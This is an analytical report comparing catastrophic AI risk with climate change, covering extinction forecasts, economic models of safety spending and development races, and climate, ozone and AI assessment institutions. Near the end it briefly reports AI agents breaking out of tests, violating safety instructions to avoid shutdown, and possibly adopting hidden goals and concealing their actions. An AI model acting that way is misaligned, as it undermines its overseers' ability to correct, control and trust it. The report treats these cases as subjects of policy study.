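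Multiplying the tournament's extinction probabilities by today's population of about 8 billion gives 30 million expected deaths for the superforecasters and 240 million for the AI experts. The superforecasters' figure lies between Bressler's two climate scenarios, while the AI experts' figure exceeds both, so which risk is larger depends on which forecasters one trusts and how much warming one expects. The comparison is rough because it leaves out AI disasters short of extinction, and because Bressler's figures assume particular climate policies while the forecasters had to guess what governments would do about AI.

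### Judgement and calibrated likelihood

Small changes to a question can shift answers by more than experts disagree with each other. According to Grace and colleagues, FRI asked college graduates about existential risk from AI with and without examples of low-probability events, and the answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but the wording affected their answers too. In 2023, those asked how likely human-level AI was by a given year expected it in 34 years, while those asked when it would reach a given probability expected it in 17.

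Even careful researchers can misinterpret survey results. FRI at first reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. It corrected its report after commenters on *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* pointed out that the experts had actually predicted that 23% of panellists would describe progress as rapid. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow could still give that answer if he expected 23% of panellists to wrongly call it rapid.

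Time limits cause trouble as well. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If the risk stayed at 10% in every decade, the risk over a century would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

That is more than six times Ord's estimate, though people quote both as "10%". Some estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no stated time limit, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists other estimates from below 0.01% to 99.9%, and notes that people also disagree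 about whether "doom" means extinction or something broader.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and engineers can sometimes calculate a failure rate from a tested theory. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no similar past events or established theory to use, so they rely on personal judgement. Nobody can check that judgement in the usual way, by comparing many forecasts with their outcomes. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of 100 unrelated events, about ten should happen if the forecasts are well calibrated, but human extinction could happen only once.

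The IPCC uses probabilities more strictly. It rates its confidence in a finding by the quality of the evidence and how consistent that evidence is. Where the evidence is good enough, it also gives a likelihood. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. These judgements draw on models that scientists can test. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten of the projections were consistent with those temperatures. The number rose to 14 after the researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

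By contrast, Bengio and colleagues say AI progress could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate dramatically before 2030. Their summary doesn't assign probabilities to these outcomes, which seems right given the evidence.

Climate science is also less certain about extreme outcomes. In 2021 the IPCC could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions, but it had low confidence in the ice-sheet processes involved. The IPCC gives no probability of human extinction, so its authority covers warming and many of its effects but not Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000.

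### Public concern and the distraction objection

In polls that ask about both AI and climate change, Americans have tended to rate climate change as the greater threat. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race, and slightly more than half said the same of climate change. In a Rethink Priorities poll that year, about 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while roughly a quarter chose climate change. Both polls came before the incidents of 2026.

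More recent polls on AI alone suggest widespread alarm. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. In September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported another poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Such answers matter to politicians but are poor evidence of how large the danger is. Many respondents also thought climate change could end the human race, which climate scientists generally don't expect.

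Critics object that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination and false information. *Nature* made this argument in a 2023 editorial. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested it in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then measured their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe increased worry about catastrophe without reducing worry about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern in every case.

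These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people swap one AI worry for another. But Hoes and Gilardi measured concern about present AI harms, not about climate change, and reading a few headlines is unlike years of political campaigning. The public's capacity for worry also does not determine how ministers divide their time or money. The closest evidence on climate is from Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021), who found little sign that COVID-19 had reduced concern about climate change in Britain.

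### Which claims the estimates can support

The estimates can't establish that the two risks are similar in size, because they vary too much and few of them measure AI and climate change over the same period and on the same scale of harm. They also provide no direct evidence on whether the two problems have a similar structure, since none of the questions concerned who causes the harm or who gains by staying out of an agreement.

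The surveys give more support to the recommendation that governments take AI risk seriously. One reader of Hanania's essay argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, which is to try to make extinction far less likely. That holds for cheap measures that would be worthwhile at either probability. Whether expensive ones, such as halting all frontier development, are worthwhile could depend on which number is closer to the truth, and the surveys can't settle that. More safety research is among the cheaper measures, and most AI researchers want it, but it doesn't require an international laboratory, since universities, companies and national institutes could also do it.

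## Economic models of spending and rivalry

Economists usually ask how much it is worth paying to reduce a danger, and whether the people who could reduce it have a reason to do so. Climate economists have worked on both questions for decades. Much of the formal work on catastrophic AI risk dates from 2025 and 2026, and it relies on assumed probabilities because estimates of the risk vary so widely between surveys.

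### Discounting and extreme losses

An external cost is harm that falls on people other than whoever causes it. Drivers pay for petrol but not for the warming it causes, so they burn more than they would if they paid for both. The standard remedy is a tax equal to the harm, which someone first has to estimate. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $190 if future losses are discounted at 2% a year, $120 at 2.5%, and $340 at 1.5%.

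Economists often build the discount rate from two parts:

discount rate = impatience + (aversion to inequality × economic growth)

The second part of the discount rate, aversion to inequality multiplied by economic growth, is included because people in a richer future would miss a dollar less. In his 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern used 0.1% for impatience, 1 for aversion to inequality and about 1.3% for growth, which gives a rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus of Yale wanted a rate closer to what investors earn, and used 1.5% for impatience and 2 for aversion to inequality. With the same growth, that gives 4.1%. A loss of $1 trillion a century from now is then worth about $250 billion today by Stern's method and $18 billion by Nordhaus's, which largely explains why Stern wanted much faster cuts in emissions. For a loss ten years away, the figures are $870 billion and $670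 billion. Discounting therefore matters much less for AI if a catastrophe is most likely in the next decade or two.

Stern and Nordhaus both assumed that economists could average over the possible outcomes. In 2009 Martin Weitzman of Harvard argued that for climate change this average might be infinite. An extra dollar matters more to people who have less. In one common formula, it is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its earlier level. Suppose a fall that deep has a 10% chance, and each further tenfold fall is ten times less likely. Multiplying the probability by the value of a dollar gives 10 for the first fall (0.1 × 100), 100 for the second (0.01 × 10,000), 1,000 for the third, and so on, so the sum has no limit. The least likely disasters dominate the sum, which would imply that people today should give up almost anything to be slightly better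 off in them. If each further fall were 1,000 times less likely, the terms would shrink and the sum would be finite. Weitzman thought the limited climate data couldn't rule out an infinite sum.

Nordhaus replied that the result holds only under narrow conditions. The value of a dollar has to rise without limit as people approach having nothing, but nobody behaves as if it does, since people accept tiny risks of death every day for modest conveniences. In his own model of the climate and the economy, even a very sensitive climate led to catastrophe only if damages also rose steeply and governments failed to respond. Weitzman had suggested capping the loss with a figure based on the value of human life. This makes the sum finite, but it then depends on the cap and on a guessed probability.

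Weitzman counted runaway computer systems among a handful of disasters comparable to extreme warming. Justifying unlimited spending to prevent each of them would not help governments divide a budget. But Nordhaus's point that governments can respond as a catastrophe develops is weaker for AI, because an AI catastrophe might come too quickly for them to learn from its early stages.

### What removing a 1% risk is worth

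Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, avoids unlimited sums by using the value that American regulators put on a life, around $10 million. They derive such figures from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth

$10,000,000 × 0.01 = $100,000

to each person, which is more than a year of average American income (about $85,000). The sum gives no weight to future generations. It also assumes that the spending removes the whole risk. If it removes less, the amount worth paying falls in proportion:

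| Share of a 1% risk removed | Worth to each person | Per year over ten years, as a share of average income |
|---|---|---|
| All | $100,000 | 11.8% |
| Half | $50,000 | 5.9% |
| A tenth | $10,000 | 1.2% |
| A hundredth | $1,000 | 0.12% |

These are the most that each reduction is worth, so a sensible government would hope to pay less.

To find the best amount, Jones builds a model in which a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. An extinction risk arrives once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in his baseline, and spending lowers it:

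remaining risk = initial risk × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]

Here x is spending, φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, the initial risk is 1% and φ is one half. Jones sets α so that spending a year's national income would eliminate half of the removable risk. Each further dollar reduces the risk slightly less than the one before.

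Under these assumptions, Jones reports that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The recommended spending falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, to 7.2% if a year's income eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. Counting the welfare of one future generation raises the recommendation to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but it was zero in a third of them, typically because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

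The baseline result is hard to square with the sum it starts from. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. Removing the whole risk is worth only $100,000, and this spending removes a third of it, worth about $33,000. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper, where ten years of spending count in full towards reducing the risk but only as one year's cost. Jones's approximate test for whether to spend anything is that

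effectiveness × years × willingness to pay > 1

In the baseline this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the cost also covers ten years, the factor of 10 cancels and the product falls to 0.3, so the best amount to spend would be zero. With the same correction but a 5% risk within the decade, spending roughly 8% of GDP a year would be worthwhile. Five per cent was the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, although that question had no time limit.

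This problem does not undermine the basic $100,000 calculation, which is more useful for judging a single project than for setting a national budget. For about 340 million Americans, eliminating a 1% risk would be worth $34 trillion, so a project costing $1 billion would break even if it removed one part in 34,000 of that risk. A well-chosen laboratory might do so even if spending several per cent of GDP would be wasteful, because the first researchers can work on the most promising ideas. The calculation is a strong reason to look for good projects but a weak reason to fund any particular one, because nobody has measured how much any safety project reduces the risk of extinction. With stakes this large, a guess of one part in 34,000 can justify almost any project, as Nordhaus might have objected.

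Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They estimate that at a 1% risk, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. This too is an upper limit, since they assume that giving up the consumption makes the good outcome certain. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

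### Current spending

The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, counted about $1.9 trillion of climate finance worldwide in 2023. No comparable count exists for AI safety research. Estimates from 2023 and 2024 put grants for it at around $100 million a year, and the British government gave the taskforce that became its AI institute an initial £100 million. Companies also pay for safety research but don't publish the cost in a form outsiders can compare. These figures predate the incidents of 2026, which have probably increased spending.

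On these numbers the world spends thousands of times as much on climate as on AI safety, but most climate finance pays for solar farms, electric cars and power lines, and investors expect to earn much of it back. Research spending is a fairer comparison, and the International Energy Agency estimates that governments spend about $50 billion a year on energy research. That is some 500 times the estimated grants for AI safety. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, and call the underinvestment "colossal".

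The gap doesn't measure how much more money AI safety research could use well. A government can cut emissions by buying wind turbines, whose effect it can predict, but there is no tested method for controlling AI systems more capable than people. A sudden hundredfold increase in the budget might therefore mostly raise the salaries of the few people qualified to look for one.

### The emissions game and the racing game

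Spending that is worthwhile for the world may not be worthwhile for any one country. Suppose that two states can each cut emissions at a cost of 3, and that each cut gives each state a benefit of 2. The table shows the net benefit to the state choosing the row.

| | Other state cuts | Other state doesn't cut |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | 1 | −1 |
| Don't cut | 2 | 0 |

Each state gets 1 more by not cutting, whatever the other does. So neither cuts and both get 0, although both would get 1 if they both cut.

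An AI race offers a prize as well as a shared danger. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) distinguishes climate dilemmas, in which people are unwilling to make a personal sacrifice for a common goal, from AI races, in which the winner gains an advantage over everyone else. For illustration, suppose the prize is worth 10. Two states share it equally in expectation if both race or both hold back, but a lone racer takes all of it. Each racer adds a probability q of a catastrophe in which each state would lose 50.

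| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | −50q |
| Race | 10 − 50q | 5 − 100q |

Whatever its rival does, racing changes a state's result by 5 − 50q, so racing is better than holding back if q is below 0.1 and worse if q is above 0.1. At q = 0.08 both states race and each expects −3, although each would get 5 if both held back. A fairly dangerous race can therefore continue, because each state counts its own losses from a catastrophe and ignores its rival's.

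New evidence about q could end this race. If both states believe that q is 0.05 and then learn that it is 0.15, each has a selfish reason to stop, even without a treaty or trust in the other. Similar news about climate change would rarely have the same effect, because there are so many emitters.

That conclusion depends on each racer adding its own danger. If the danger instead comes only from the most advanced system anywhere, a second racer adds none. A state whose rival races then gets 5 − 50q by racing and −50q by holding back, so racing is better however large q is. If the rival holds back, racing is still worthwhile only if q is below 0.1. When q is higher, each state wants to stop if the other stops and to continue if the other continues, so both may keep racing even if they know the danger.

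*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that can end in disaster. It starts from remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In the model, if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop by a definite point. If they learn of a stop too slowly, neither may ever stop, which makes disaster certain. If trust is low, so that each firm thinks its rival is probably the type that never stops, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm, because a firm that expects to learn quickly of its rival's stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

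A joint safety laboratory could supply evidence about the danger, but in this second kind of race states would also need a way to check whether their rivals had stopped, a task closer to inspection than to research.

### Whether safety research encourages racing

In the first game, research that works as intended can leave everyone worse off. Suppose q is 0.15, so both states hold back and each gets 5. If researchers then halve q to 0.075, racing becomes the better choice and both states race. The chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 15%, and each state's expected result falls to −2.5.

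If q had started at 0.08, both states would already have been racing. Halving it to 0.04 would then have cut the chance of catastrophe from 16% to 8% and raised each state's result from −3 to 1. Whether safety research helps therefore depends on whether fear of catastrophe is holding developers back. In 2026 some companies paused work after their agents broke out of tests, but frontier development overall continued, which looks more like the case in which research helps. The situation could change if developers came to believe that the next generation of models was too dangerous to build.

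*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) is the main published source for the objection that safer technology invites more risk-taking. It models states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. A state that is behind waits until it has caught up if the rivalry is moderate or its own abilities are limited, so the objection matters most for bitter, closely matched rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural support. Participants in a simplified race responded to their opponents' earlier choices, and those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. People playing a short game are a rough guide to governments, but the results are some evidence that risk-taking depends on rivalry as well as on appetite for risk.

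In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) later found that seat-belt laws saved lives, with little sign that they led to more dangerous driving. Unlike drivers, developers in an AI race are competing for a prize, so safety improvements could encourage them to take more risks than drivers do.

A second model by the same economists gives a reason to doubt the objection. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. "Pacing" means developing no faster than safety allows. Let λ be the rate at which disaster strikes once a firm is ahead of safety, g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the top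 development speed, α the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. For a constant λ there are two thresholds:

pacing can't last if λ < (1 − g)(α − β)

racing can't last if λ > (1 − g)α

Between the two thresholds, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. With α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.3, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances at half the top speed, and only racing can last. If safety advances at nine-tenths of the top speed, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and only pacing can last. Faster safety progress ends the race here because a firm that waits for safety gives up little growth.

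But in the same model, lowering λ makes racing more attractive. With safety at nine-tenths of the top speed, halving λ from 0.3 to 0.15 makes racing possible again. The two kinds of safety research therefore have opposite effects on the race. Methods that let developers build a powerful system safely, and sooner, favour restraint, while better ways to contain a system that nobody knows how to control make recklessness less dangerous. A laboratory would probably produce some of both, and the same result might have both effects. The model also treats the speed of safety progress as fixed, although firms partly determine it through their spending.

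Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares safety research with slowing down. He models three laboratories developing AI from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, racing at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three laboratories instead follow a common rule on how much compute to use for making models more capable, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If the race continues but every laboratory devotes 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, the chance falls only to 53.6%.

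Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations. He also assumes that quadrupling the compute for safety only doubles what dedicated research adds, and that half of all safety learning happens without such research. If dedicated research were much more productive, the 53.6% would be lower. His result is still a reason not to expect research to make up for speed. Similarly, he concludes that the audits in the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 might reduce risk but do not reduce what each company gains from going faster.

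The case for sharing safety research is stronger when rivals will race anyway. In the first game, if both states are racing, cutting a rival's q from 0.08 to 0.04 is worth 2 to the state that shares the method. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue without a formal model that no state gains if a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to give away any solution it finds. Their historical example is that the United States decided to share information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think joint safety research might succeed even if attempts to restrict AI fail.

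Rendall and colleagues also raise a concern similar to the objection. They believe complacency has set in about nuclear weapons, and that governments and companies may become complacent about AI too if it appears to be under control. States in the game know that q has fallen to 0.075, but complacent states might wrongly believe it is 0.01. A laboratory that reported how far a safety method had failed, and under which conditions, would reduce this problem more than one that announced only its successes.

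### Few developers and many emitters

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, examine how the number of competitors affects the danger. Each team has some ability to build AI and chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow it down, so its score is ability minus safety. The team with the highest score builds AI first, and the chance of disaster is whatever its precautions fail to cover. If no team knows how able it or its rivals are, the result is

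chance of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here n is the number of teams, and μ measures how much ability varies compared with what a team can gain by cutting precautions. Enmity, e, runs from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Merging two of the five teams lowers the chance to 75%, while adding a sixth raises it to 83%. Halving e, the enmity between teams, lowers it to 60% for five teams. A joint frontier laboratory could therefore help by replacing rivals or building trust between them, but would do harm if it were just another competitor. The model is very simple, since every team starts out equally likely to win and none can drop out. Gan also finds that laboratories race harder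 when there are more of them.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information could increase the risk of disaster. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own ability, and stays at 67% if each also learns its rival's. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but may compete harder when they discover they are close. The information in these models is about who is ahead, while the evidence that ended the race in the first game was about how dangerous the technology is. A laboratory that tests AI models will tend to produce both kinds of information, and publishing a ranking of developers could undo some of the benefit of publishing its findings about the danger.

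Emissions come from billions of people, and no country bears more than a small part of the harm it causes. Suppose the total benefit of a cut is 4, as in the two-state example, but 200 countries share it equally. Each gets 0.02, including the one that paid 3 for the cut. Scientists would have to discover that the benefit was 150 times larger before a country would cut emissions for its own sake. In a race among three AI companies, each bears about a third of their combined losses, so a much smaller increase in the estimated harm could change its decision. This comparison leaves out losses to everyone else. A company can lose at most its own business and its owners' lives, which may be a tiny part of the world's losses in a catastrophe.

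The supply of chips is even more concentrated than AI development. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could limit or monitor AI development through these companies, whereas no similarly small group of companies controls the supply of fossil fuels.

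The number of competitors in AI may not stay small. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence, though few had the money to compete at the frontier. They expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Controlling the chip supply would then be much less useful, and the number of potential competitors would be closer to the number of greenhouse gas emitters.

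## The record of climate institutions and their AI counterparts

Governments have largely solved the problem of ozone depletion. A few chemical companies made most of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels. Nearly four decades of climate reports and treaties have slowed the growth of emissions but not yet reversed it.

### Climate agreements and emissions

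The Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists that tracks emissions, gives roughly these figures for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry:

| Year | Event | Billion tonnes of CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Two UN agencies found the IPCC | 22 |
| 1992 | Framework Convention on Climate Change | 23 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | 24 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | 35 |
| 2025 | Ten years after Paris | 38 |

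Nearly every country joined the Framework Convention, which committed them to preventing dangerous human interference with the climate. It asked rich countries to aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000, but set no penalty for missing the target.

Kyoto set binding emissions limits for 37 industrialised countries, averaging 5% below 1990 levels over 2008–2012. China and India had no limits, and the United States never ratified the treaty. Igor Shishlov and colleagues (2016) found that all 36 countries that took full part complied, nine of them by using emissions credits from other countries. But much of the reduction came from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc, most of which happened before any country signed. Kyoto failed at its larger purpose, as world emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

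Under the Paris Agreement, each government sets its own target and has to submit a new one every five years, but nothing obliges it to meet the target. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming by 2100, down from the 3 to 3.5 °C projected when governments adopted the agreement. Cheaper solar panels and batteries explain part of the improvement, and national subsidies and Chinese factories probably did more to lower their price than any treaty.

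### How the IPCC reaches agreement

Governments first approve the outline of an IPCC report and nominate experts. The scientists who lead the IPCC then choose the authors, who work unpaid and assess published studies. Outside experts review a first draft, and experts and governments review a second. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 sources and dealt with 78,007 comments.

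Government delegates then meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and every delegation has to agree to each line. The authors attend and can refuse wording that their chapters don't support. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them.

This process is slow. Governments approved the outline of the 2021 report in September 2017, nearly four years before publication. The report included no new studies after January 2021, so even its latest evidence was six months old when it appeared.

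Governments find it hard to dispute a finding they have approved themselves. In 1995 Saudi Arabia and Kuwait opposed a sentence that cautiously attributed some warming to people. In 2021 every delegation, including theirs, approved a summary calling human influence on the climate "unequivocal".

Governments can also use the approval procedure to remove findings that embarrass them. In 2014 they cut figures on emissions by country income group from the summary on reducing emissions, although the figures stayed in the full report. Approving a summary doesn't bind them to act on it. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the UN climate conference "welcome" a report on 1.5 °C of warming whose summary they had approved two months earlier. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of the IPCC and the Framework Convention.

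### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. It first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into an almost complete ban from 1996. Countries have since eliminated nearly 99% of the chemicals it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

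DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but CFCs made up only around 2% of its sales, and it could develop and sell the replacements. Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed not to trade CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that refused to join risked losing its suppliers or customers. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and a fund to help pay for the change.

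The treaty also served the self-interest of the United States, the world's largest economy. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Cass Sunstein (2007) reports an American government estimate that it would cost the country $21 billion and bring long-term benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. The United States therefore had little reason to free-ride, a problem that has done great damage to climate policy.

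AI is closer to ozone than to climate in how few companies governments would have to control, at least while so few firms make advanced chips. Hassabis's plan to deny untested models access to the American market would work much like the Montreal Protocol's trade rules. But CFCs were a minor product for DuPont, while frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and states want them for economic and military power. Nobody yet has a substitute that offers the same abilities without the danger. If safety research produced one, AI would become much more like the ozone problem.

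Enforcement would also be harder for AI. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that air samples showed someone was emitting a banned CFC. Other scientists later traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. A secret training run leaves no trace in the air, so inspectors would have to monitor chips, electricity use or the companies themselves.

The Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening its limits would suit an AI treaty well. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years, and a large enough majority of members can then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, without every country having to ratify the change. Governments signed the treaty before scientists had established what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole, and strengthened it as the evidence improved. An AI treaty could also start with modest limits, though its members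 would need to revise them far more often.

### The argument from asymmetry

Chatonsky (2026), a company director who invests in AI firms, argues in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* that the world is taking only one of two "civilisation-scale risks" seriously. He contrasts the climate treaties, hundreds of billions of dollars of spending and Australia's compulsory climate disclosures with the response to the loss of control over AI, which consists of a few underfunded institutes, voluntary commitments and a research community that would fit in one conference hall. He grants that AI is the more uncertain danger, but thinks its worst outcome is more severe and could come sooner. He therefore argues that governments should treat climate change as "the urgent certainty" and AI as a bet on preventing an irreversible disaster. He thinks governments neglect AI because that is the easiest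 course, not because anyone decided to on principle.

Some of the difference is justified. Climate institutions grew over decades as the evidence accumulated, and much climate spending buys equipment that is known to work. In 1991, three years after the IPCC's founding, there was no climate treaty. Three years after the first AI safety summit, governments have commissioned international assessments and set up several testing institutes, a respectable start by comparison. This is less reassuring if governments have less time to deal with AI than they had with climate change.

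Chatonsky somewhat overstates the gap between climate and AI institutions. He says there is no mandatory safety testing before deployment, but since August 2025 European law has required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. His main proposal is an independent scientific panel under the United Nations, but the General Assembly had appointed one four months before he wrote. He also asks for things that panel lacks, including a reporting cycle of perhaps six months, shared facilities for testing models and protection for researchers who report problems.

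Critics can reply that climate policy is a strange model. The institutions Chatonsky lists existed for some or all of a period in which annual emissions rose by about 70%, and governments may have used pledges as a substitute for action. He acknowledges that the climate response is insufficient, but asks where the world would be without the IPCC. Nobody can observe that world, but the fall in projected warming since 2015 suggests that climate policy as a whole has helped. The most visible progress has come from measures that changed what people build and buy, such as subsidies for solar power.

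AI policy may already be repeating the pattern. The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were relatively well prepared in their institutions and organisation but weaker at testing AI systems and verifying compliance.

### The AI counterparts of the IPCC

Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads a team of more than 30 writers. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who comment on drafts but can't overrule the writers. The report lists China among the nominating countries, but not the United States. It makes no policy recommendations. The second edition dropped subjects such as privacy, copyright and bias to concentrate on risks from the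 most capable models. It records that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing such risks in 2025, and that most of these efforts remain voluntary. Several companies released models with extra safeguards that year because their tests couldn't rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

The United Nations panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, has a broader mandate that covers AI's benefits as well as its risks. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The members come from every region, serve for three years in a personal capacity, and elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only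 the United States and Paraguay against, and an American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate", as Newsday reports.

Like the IPCC, the panel assesses existing research and avoids telling governments what to do, but governments don't have to approve its text as they do the IPCC's. Its mandate excludes military AI, including some of the uses that worry governments most.

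The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in the three months after its first meeting in March. The panel warns that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and that evidence of disobedience is accumulating. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, but found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. It also acknowledges large gaps in its knowledge. For instance, studies show that AI lowers the expertise needed to develop biological weapons, but the panel could not say how much this raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic. The UN (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

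### Whether assessment can keep pace

The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that rate continued, the increase over one reporting cycle would be

growth in task length = 2^(months in the cycle ÷ months per doubling)

If the trend continued, the tasks AI models can complete would become about 100 to 3,400 times longer over the 47 months the IPCC needed for its 2021 report. They would become 3 to 8 times longer over a year and about 2 to 3 times longer over Chatonsky's six months. Nobody knows whether the trend will last, and an explanation of why models deceive their testers should stay accurate for longer than a test score. But a four-year cycle would still be useless for describing what current models can do.

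Even the panel's report was soon out of date. The report, published on 1 July, described AI systems violating safety instructions to avoid shutdown "in laboratory settings". Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems 15 days later. The panel responded with a special brief on 21 September, less than a month after the investigators published their findings. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief's immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected. The panel's graver concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

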